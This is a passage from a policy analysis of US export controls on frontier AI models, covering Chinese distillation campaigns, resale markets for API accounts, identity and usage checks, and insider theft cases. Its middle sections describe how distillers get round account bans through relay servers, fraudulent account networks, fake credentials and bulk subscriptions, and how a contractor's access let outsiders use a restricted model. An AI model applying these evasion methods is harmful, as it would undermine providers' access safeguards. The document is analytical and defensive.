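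Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and has long argued for tighter export controls. Outsiders also can't inspect the request data. But other American companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and Google later recorded attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo in February 2026, and Mahmood discussed it in testimony to the committee that April.

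Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and making 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and found military researchers training Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is the closest public evidence to the danger Lutnick cited in June, although it shows answers being used to train other systems, not an intelligence service using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 directly.

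### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

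Foreign users can reportedly reach the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, services that offer many models through one connection, and resellers. Some Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers.

The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They support this with lists of models and skills, but one list conflicts with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used the two newer models for later updates, but not for the original R1.

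The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so account controls could not have kept Moonshot from using it.

### How much of China's progress this explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

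After a White House memo in April accused groups, mainly Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", the Chinese embassy called the claim pure slander, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were more conciliatory at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

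The number of exchanges does not measure how much distillation contributed. Anthropic counted 20 times as many exchanges from Moonshot as from DeepSeek, but the experiment with 1,000 chosen answers shows that a small, well-chosen set can beat a random one. Measuring the contribution would require training the same model with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese companies could do with their own models.

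Distillation also has limits as a way to catch up. The student model's developer still needs chips and a good base model, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. So the view that distillation helped a good deal fits the evidence better than either the official's claim that it was the "main reason" or the embassy's denial.

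### The market in resold accounts

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so customers there go through resellers. A reseller gathers many accounts and passes its customers' requests through them, so Anthropic sees the reseller's server instead of the customer. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

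The trade is fairly open. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who advertise openly and take payment in yuan. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building were in this business, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. By October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) was reporting rapid growth in the trade.

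The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the market by scanning the internet for the resellers' relay servers. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, none of which had more than about 11% of them.

Many of these customers may just want a good coding assistant. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thought the volume could fit automated querying, but it could not read the requests and so did not confirm distillation. The ratio could also come from ordinary programming, because a coding assistant often sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and gets back a few changed lines.

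*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions sellers who misrepresent their products. A Chinese developer that unknowingly bought answers from a cheaper model would learn less than one would expect from the number of exchanges.

### Whether the accounts were in allied countries

Officials judging an exemption for allies would want to know how many of these accounts came from allied countries, but they can't tell from the public evidence. Anthropic's February report doesn't list countries for the accounts or the resellers. The agencies' summary sorts the routes by type, and Feldman describes the accounts only as registered abroad.

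Researchers and reporters give only a few locations, and these differ. The resellers in the office building were in Beijing. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions connections to servers in countries such as Singapore, which was not one of the 18 partners in the diffusion rule. Team Cymru closely studied one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, to which over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected. This does not show that the United States is the main source, because the researchers chose the cluster and a server's location is weak evidence of where someone registered the accounts behind it.

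Suppose a reseller in Beijing opens 1,000 accounts with false German details. A ban on all foreign users would require Anthropic to close them, while an exemption for allies would appear to cover them. But the reseller chose German details because they worked, and under the ban it would have the same reason to choose American ones. If Anthropic could tell that the details were false, it could close the accounts under either rule.

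An exemption matters more when a real German lends or sells a genuine account. A total ban would remove that account, and the reseller would have to find an American willing to do the same. This might raise the reseller's costs, but the bulk subscriptions and third-party services the agencies describe suggest that resellers and their customers have many other ways to get access.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 30 days by then, including the few days before the June shutdown. If the agencies are right, even a shutdown for everyone did not stop Moonshot from getting enough answers to be useful, because it could collect them in the first few days or after the model came back. Excluding only allies would have been a weaker measure than that shutdown.

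### What location and payment reveal

A provider can easily look up a customer's network address, but a relay hides the customer's real location. A payment card shows the issuing bank and perhaps a billing address, but a stolen card shows someone else's details, and an employer's card gives no information about the employee. A phone number shows roughly where someone got it, but some services in the resale market supply numbers to pass sign-up checks.

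Even honest answers to all of these would not reveal a user's nationality. The Chinese analyst at the London bank has a British address, card and phone number, as does her British colleague. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June because, according to Lawfare, it could not sort its users by national origin in real time.

### Checking who owns a company

Ownership is a more useful test for business customers. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, including China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic cited the risk of distillation and laws that can compel such companies to cooperate with intelligence services.

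In 2025 Anthropic, which already barred use of its AI inside China, also blocked sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but only the test of foreign ownership was new. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) said the test could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

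The machinery maker in Stuttgart would lose access under this rule if its Shanghai parent owned more than half of it. A German competitor with a 30% Chinese shareholder would normally keep access unless that shareholder controlled it in some other way. The rule is harder to apply to longer chains of ownership. If a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore company that owns 60% of a Stuttgart one, its indirect share of the Stuttgart company is only 36%, but it can control both companies through the majority stakes. Anthropic's wider test, which covers ownership structures that subject a company to control, should cover this case, but someone would first have to discover the chain.

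A company's real owners can be hard to trace. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, compares the problem with the spyware trade, where cross-border investment obscures ownership. It argues that restrictions on named companies and countries stay fixed while company structures change.

The ownership rule also works only on customers who give their real names. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba took place more than seven months after the rule began, through accounts that did not disclose any connection with Alibaba. The rule can stop an honest subsidiary from signing up, and it gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account once it learns who is behind it, but it does little to help Anthropic find that out.

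### Asking for identity documents

A provider that wants to know a user's nationality has to ask for evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before using certain advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it more expensive to open thousands of accounts.

That check establishes that an account belongs to a real person with a document, which is enough for many kinds of fraud control, but an export rule based on nationality also depends on citizenship and permanent residency. An American driving licence does not normally show citizenship. A passport does, but an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British under the EAR, and a provider that sees only his Indian passport will misclassify him. It will also misclassify an Indian green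 card holder in Texas, who is not a foreign person under the rules.

The resale market has adapted to these checks too. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes brokers who create fake credentials and a trade that exploits people for their biometric data, such as face images. Even a provider that correctly matches a face to a passport may not know who will use the account a week later. With a business customer, the provider may have checked only one administrator among thousands of users.

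These checks also burden honest users. Stored passport scans are a tempting target for thieves, including the intelligence services the rule is supposed to keep out. Some people have no suitable document, or come from a country whose documents the provider does not accept. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to link their name to questions about a government. If the provider also checks nationality, a refugee who is not a foreign person under the EAR could lose access because the form has no option for that status.

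These burdens are easier to justify for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because a bank that wants to search its own systems for flaws can reasonably show who will do the work. Asking every Fable 5 subscriber for a passport would mean protecting a huge number of identity documents, most of them belonging to people who want help with emails and spreadsheets.

### Watching how people use the model

The fifth kind of check is on account activity. Anthropic searches for one narrow type of request repeated tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same times. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more usage than expected for their price.

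Distillation has to be detected across accounts. The Alibaba campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 640,000 a day. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is only about 26 per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily reach. A daily limit on each account would have missed most of the campaign unless the limit was very low.

Usage patterns do not reveal nationality either, but they are much more direct evidence of distillation. A provider that finds a coordinated effort can stop it whether the accounts belong to a Chinese company, an American reseller or a German student who sold his password. The main weakness is that a pattern appears only after someone has collected many answers, and a small set collected to copy a narrow skill may never stand out.

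False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them used for distillation, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distilling accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts would be used for distillation.

One of the agencies' recommendations is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that they gain less. This can work well against a developer that trains on the answers without noticing. But a hospital wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, and it could not complain because it would not know. When the evidence is weak, a provider would do better to slow the account down or ask who is using it. It could reserve altered answers for accounts that several separate signs link to the same distillation campaign.

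The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies, resellers of API access and allied nations to share what they find. A reseller that spreads its accounts over five providers may not look suspicious to any of them. Anthropic can only disconnect an account seller in Germany or Japan, but local police can question the seller, and they have more reason to help if their own country's banks and hospitals are lawful customers.

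## Employees and contractors as transfer paths

Some of a developer's own staff can copy a model's weights, read its source code or learn its unpublished training methods, and checks on customer accounts do not cover this access.

The deemed-export rule also applies more clearly to staff than to customers. An American engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a French colleague in San Francisco releases technology in the ordinary sense, whereas it is debatable whether answering a customer's prompt counts as a release. But few AI research secrets are on the control list, so her employer would seldom need a licence.

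Some laboratory work produces controlled information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of pre-release tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the model answers well, the person running the test may receive controlled technical data. Staff also work with internal versions that are usually more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards.

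### What the June order meant for staff

In June, Anthropic could sort its employees by nationality, but not its customers. American employers must check that each new hire may legally work in the country. A company that petitions for a skilled-worker visa must also state on the form whether it needs an export licence to share technology with the worker.

Anthropic therefore had to bar its own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of them had presumably helped to build the models, and the company was trying to repair Fable 5's safeguards at the time. The letter of 26 June exempted these employees from the licence requirement, but the clause Axios quoted mentions only Mythos 5. If the exemption covered only that model, they could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, four days before they could use Fable 5, which was built for the public.

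The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees and contractors of Anthropic's customers may reach a restricted model without logging in to it. For example, a company's internal coding tool might pass their requests to Fable 5 automatically. To comply, the company would have to find every such connection and know who was using each tool.

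Officials had already floated a wider ban that would have barred foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. The industry objected, and Trump left the idea out of his executive order of 2 June. The letter to Anthropic ten days later revived the industry's worry about a crackdown on foreign researchers.

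About a week before Lutnick's letter, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to work with willing AI companies on securing their most advanced models. The memorandum lists "personnel vetting" as one kind of help the agencies could offer. Lutnick's letter excluded Anthropic's foreign employees whether or not they had been vetted.

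### How many researchers a nationality rule would affect

About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security. The figure is more than three years old, and it doesn't show how many people an order like Lutnick's would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, so they are not foreign persons under the EAR, and "foreign-educated" can include Americans who earned degrees abroad.

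Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a research project that tracks AI talent. It found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Where people studied is an imperfect guide to their citizenship, and the figure doesn't measure who works at American companies.

The developers do not publish the share of foreign persons on their own staff. At Anthropic or OpenAI it is probably well below 70%, but it could still be large enough that excluding foreign staff would disrupt research.

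### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

The best-documented case of theft from an American AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. His job was to write software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, so Google let him read confidential documents about those data centres.

Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied many of these documents to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case concerned infrastructure, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model's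 weights.

The month after Ding began copying, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded a second company, Zhisuan, and did not tell Google about either one. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) quotes a document he sent to colleagues at Zhisuan about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched its records of his network activity and found earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

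In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had finished copying the documents months earlier.

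Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October and that he is appealing his conviction.

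Ding's conduct was a better warning sign than his nationality. He had moved more than a thousand confidential files out of Google, spent five months in China and taken a senior position at a company there without disclosing it. A rule based on nationality would have flagged him, but also every other Chinese engineer at Google.

BIS might have stopped him by requiring a licence to show such designs to Chinese citizens and then refusing to grant one. But an officer reviewing his case in 2019 would probably have found nothing against him except his citizenship. Prosecutors did not charge him with an export offence, and BIS began its controls on AI chips only in October 2022, after he had started copying.

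Other engineers have stolen valuable technology without being foreign persons or sending it abroad. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, took trade secrets when he left for Uber, an American rival. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), but Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

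Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a California company, stole designs for detecting missile launches and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong was born in China but had been an American citizen since 2011, so the deemed-export rule placed no limit on what his employer could show him.

### A leak between companies in Taiwan and Japan

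Technology stolen from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, went to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. Groups with ties to China have regularly targeted Taiwanese companies (Fortune, 2025), but this theft involved two friendly economies, Taiwan and Japan.

Chen Li-ming left his engineering job at TSMC to join the marketing division of a Tokyo Electron subsidiary. From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the etching equipment TSMC uses for its 2-nanometre chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and sell more of them to TSMC. The court found that he was trying to improve his own job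 performance (ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026)).

In April 2026, the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million). The court may suspend the fine if the company pays the same amount in compensation to TSMC and to the treasury. The defendants could still appeal. Tokyo Electron has said it found no evidence that the technology reached anyone else.

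A check for Chinese citizens or Chinese owners would have missed this leak. Chen's role was more informative than nationality or ownership, because he had moved from TSMC to one of its suppliers and was still asking his old colleagues for documents. An exemption for allies would have made no difference, since the engineers passed the information within Taiwan, and BIS counted Taiwan and Japan among its 18 partners in 2025.

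TSMC discovered the leak through an internal investigation and reported it. Taiwan then applied its National Security Act, which protects a list of "national core key technologies", and prosecutors held the subsidiary liable for failing to supervise Chen. Unlike an export licence, this liability gives employers a reason to check what their recruits bring with them.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

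Contractors can expose a model without having its weights. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small private online group had been using Mythos Preview, the earlier model in Project Glasswing, since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in partly by using the access of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

Bloomberg's report is well supported, because the group showed the news outlet screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. According to The Next Web, it said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own core systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

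As far as anyone has reported, the group was able to use the model but did not obtain a copy of it. A source told Bloomberg that the members had not used it for hacking. Their nationalities are not public, so the useful warning sign was that the contractor had access to a restricted model and worked at a site Anthropic did not run.

An export rule would have applied only if someone in the group was a foreign person. An American contractor who lets American friends use his account is not exporting anything, even if the model is dangerous. Anthropic could reduce this risk by tying each contractor's access to a particular person, device and task, and by ending that access when the task is done.

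David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies on Anthropic's list. He also inferred that if an online forum could get in, China must have done so already. The first point follows from the numbers, but the second is a guess with no published evidence.

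### Why prosecutions give no leak rate

These cases show how insiders leak, but estimating how often people of each nationality do it would require knowing how many employees had similar access and leaked nothing, and how many leaked without being caught. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a thief quietly, because a trial draws attention to their weak security.

Investigators find more leaks where they look harder. Suppose two groups of 1,000 employees each contain 10 people who leak. If investigators catch half of the leakers in the first group and a tenth in the second, they will bring five cases in the first group and one in the second. Judged by case counts, the first group would seem five times as dangerous, though both leak at the same rate.

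American investigators have focused especially on links with China. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors towards theft and espionage connected with that country. One defendant, the Tennessee engineering professor Anming Hu, was accused of hiding ties to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him of every charge in September 2021 (LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021)). Counting everyone charged would therefore overstate the number of leaks, as would counting Ding's espionage convictions.

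The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A skilled intelligence service would try to recruit people who never attract attention, and its successes would not appear in court records, so a small number of prosecutions is poor evidence that a laboratory is safe.

### Limiting what each person can reach

Companies that handle controlled technology have employed foreign engineers for decades without applying for a licence for each one. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access which technology and on what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

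Just Security proposes that AI developers adopt such plans and match their checks to the harm each employee could do:

| What the employee can do | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities | A deeper review of travel, business ties and contacts in countries of concern |
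| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous checks, including a detailed questionnaire, a review of finances and foreign influence, and continuing vetting |

The scheme is sensible, but Ding might have received only the lightest check under it, because prosecutors described him as working on data-centre software rather than handling weights. A developer should therefore also list chip designs, training code and unpublished methods as sensitive assets.

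Reducing the number of people with access can lower the risk of a leak more than excluding people by nationality. In the earlier example, 200 employees can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in a year, which gives the group a 2% chance. If 60 of them are foreign persons, excluding those 60 lowers the chance to 1.4%. Cutting the group to 20 people, whatever their nationality, lowers it to 0.2%.

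Limiting access to 20 people is still safer than excluding foreigners, even if the foreign employees are ten times as likely to leak as the Americans. The chance of a leak from all 200 employees is then about 7.1%. Excluding the 60 foreigners lowers it to 1.4%, and keeping only 14 Americans and 6 foreigners, the same proportions as in the full group, lowers it to about 0.7%.

A developer can also require two people to approve any copy of the weights. If each of the 20 people is independently willing to leak at the original rate, the chance that at least two are willing is about 1 in 500,000. In practice, one person might persuade or deceive another, so the protection would be weaker.

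Some developers have also tightened physical access. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's measures included fingerprint scanners and computers isolated from other networks. These measures apply to American and foreign engineers alike.

Most companies record who opened which file, but an employee can get controlled information from an internal model without opening a file. Just Security therefore recommends recording what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These records help only if someone examines them in time; Google was already logging file transfers when Ding made his first uploads.

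Some jobs would still require a licence. Each application covers one person, and the employer has to keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Existing licence exceptions let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens.

The State Department's arms rules are harder to work with, because the department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese citizens out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. This still excludes people by nationality, but only from a few tasks.

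### Discrimination law and dual nationals

American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also forbids most of them to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. These rules conflict with export law less than employers sometimes fear, because the EAR do not treat any of those people as foreign persons. The ban on citizenship discrimination also has an exception for discrimination that a law or regulation requires. That exception would probably have covered Anthropic when it obeyed the June letter.

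Employers can face legal action when they go further than export law requires. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department findings that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum, wrongly claiming that export rules forbade hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025. A laboratory that stopped hiring anyone born in China would exclude American citizens such as Gong, which the EAR would not justify.

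Disclosure rules can complicate vetting people by their contacts. In California, where most leading developers are headquartered, an employer that pays an outside firm for certain background reports must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the requirement can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence because they do not want candidates to see a counterintelligence assessment.

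Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the employer only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but an employee who lost access because of a mistake might never learn what the mistake was. Allowing an appeal to an official who could see the file would help. Reviewing contacts can also reintroduce nationality as a factor indirectly, because an engineer who grew up in Shanghai is much more likely to have family there.

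American arms export rules have conflicted with discrimination law in allied countries. The State Department counts every citizenship a person holds, so an Australian company that received American military technology could need separate permission for an Australian employee who was also a Chinese citizen. If it took the employee off the project instead, it risked breaking Australian law. Several defence companies, including a Boeing subsidiary, asked Australian state tribunals for exemptions from discrimination law. Canadian companies had similar disputes.

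In 2011, the State Department added an exemption, section 126.18, to its arms export rules. An approved foreign company may share unclassified military items with employees who hold other nationalities if the host government has given them a security clearance. Otherwise, the company can screen them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or citizens, and business ties. Nationality alone does not bar anyone under the rule, but a person with substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion.

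Lutnick's June letter had no comparable provision for a commercial AI model. If Commerce adopted one for Mythos 5, the Chinese analyst at the British bank in London could qualify, although her yearly visits to her parents in Shanghai might count against her. The State Department's exemption covers a company's regular employees, including some long-term contract staff who work under its direction. The Indian contractor in Ottawa works for an outside firm, so the Canadian ministry's approval would probably not cover her.

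## What shutting allies out costs, and what it buys

Vetting customers and staff lowers the risk of giving allies access to a model, but officials must still decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Supporters of an exemption say that shutting allies out weakens the defence of shared software, damages trust, drives customers to foreign competitors and endangers allies' help with chip controls. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

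### Finding flaws before attackers do

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity by early June, about 200 each. On 2 June, the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

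Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 of the countries. Most were close American allies, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, but the list also included India and Switzerland, which were not among the 18 partners in the 2025 diffusion rule.

Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start, and Lutnick sent his letter only ten days later, so many foreign partners probably lost promised access rather than a tool they were already using. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may have been one of them. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, says the agency was cut off, but Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) says only that Anthropic had promised it access in June. Two American companies,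 Dragos and Cisco, kept using Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. European banks were still waiting for Mythos when the G7 met mid-month.

ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was 90 days after Lutnick's letter, and for the last 72 of those days Anthropic did not need a licence to supply the agency. But the company was still coordinating with the US government on foreign partners, so an exemption in export law would not necessarily have ended the wait.

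The delay mattered because Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast was right, ENISA spent between a quarter and a half of that time waiting.

Allies still got some of the benefits of Glasswing. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a German hospital gets the fix too. But American partners are unlikely to check software that only German hospitals use. Shutting allies out can also hurt the United States. Many American companies use business software from the German company SAP, so they are safer if SAP can find the flaws in its own software.

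Defenders without Mythos had other tools. Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, which then ran on the public model Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. An agency with hundreds of unrepaired flaws would gain little from finding hundreds more.

In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can use Claude Security to have the model scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This would suit allied users whom officials only partly trust. But a list of unrepaired flaws is still useful to an attacker,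 so Anthropic has to make sure customers scan only code they own.

### What allied leaders said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reacted mildly to the order. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify." French president Emmanuel Macron promoted joint work on AI with India. Two members of the European Parliament were blunter, with Christophe Grudler of France saying the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands warning of "digital colonization."

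It is harder to say what allies did because of the order. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) describes a European Commission package to support home-grown AI and a Canadian plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Both came out in June, but such plans take governments months to prepare, so Lutnick's letter can't have prompted them. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI, though the announcement doesn't show that the group can build one.

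France's decision to replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier is more clearly linked to the order. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the loss of access to Anthropic's models as a reason. Palantir was not involved in that dispute, so the order seems to have made at least one government more wary of American suppliers in general.

Allied governments lost some trust in the United States and began to hedge, but they kept asking for American models. The European Commission said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA got access after five months of negotiations.

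### Models sold as free of American controls

Competitors quickly used the order in their advertising. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter. Z.ai promised "borderless" access, since anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

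Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. They may be right about the slogans, but Z.ai could not have trained and tested a large model in a day. It would probably have released GLM-5.2 that month anyway.

They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The rise began well before June, and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and many probably care a lot about price, so they are a poor guide to what a German bank with a long contract would do.

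Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the American company Corridor, said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. A backup contract costs the main supplier little revenue unless the customer starts using it. Some of these companies were American. They would have had the same reason to want a backup even if the order had exempted allies, because Anthropic might still have shut the models down for everyone.

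The claim that the order drove customers away from American developers is plausible but unproven, because none of these sources counts the customers who left for that reason. A good test would compare allied and American customers' spending on Anthropic's models before and after June. Both groups lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, so a bigger fall among allied customers would suggest that they feared future export controls, not just another outage.

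### Why chip controls need allied help

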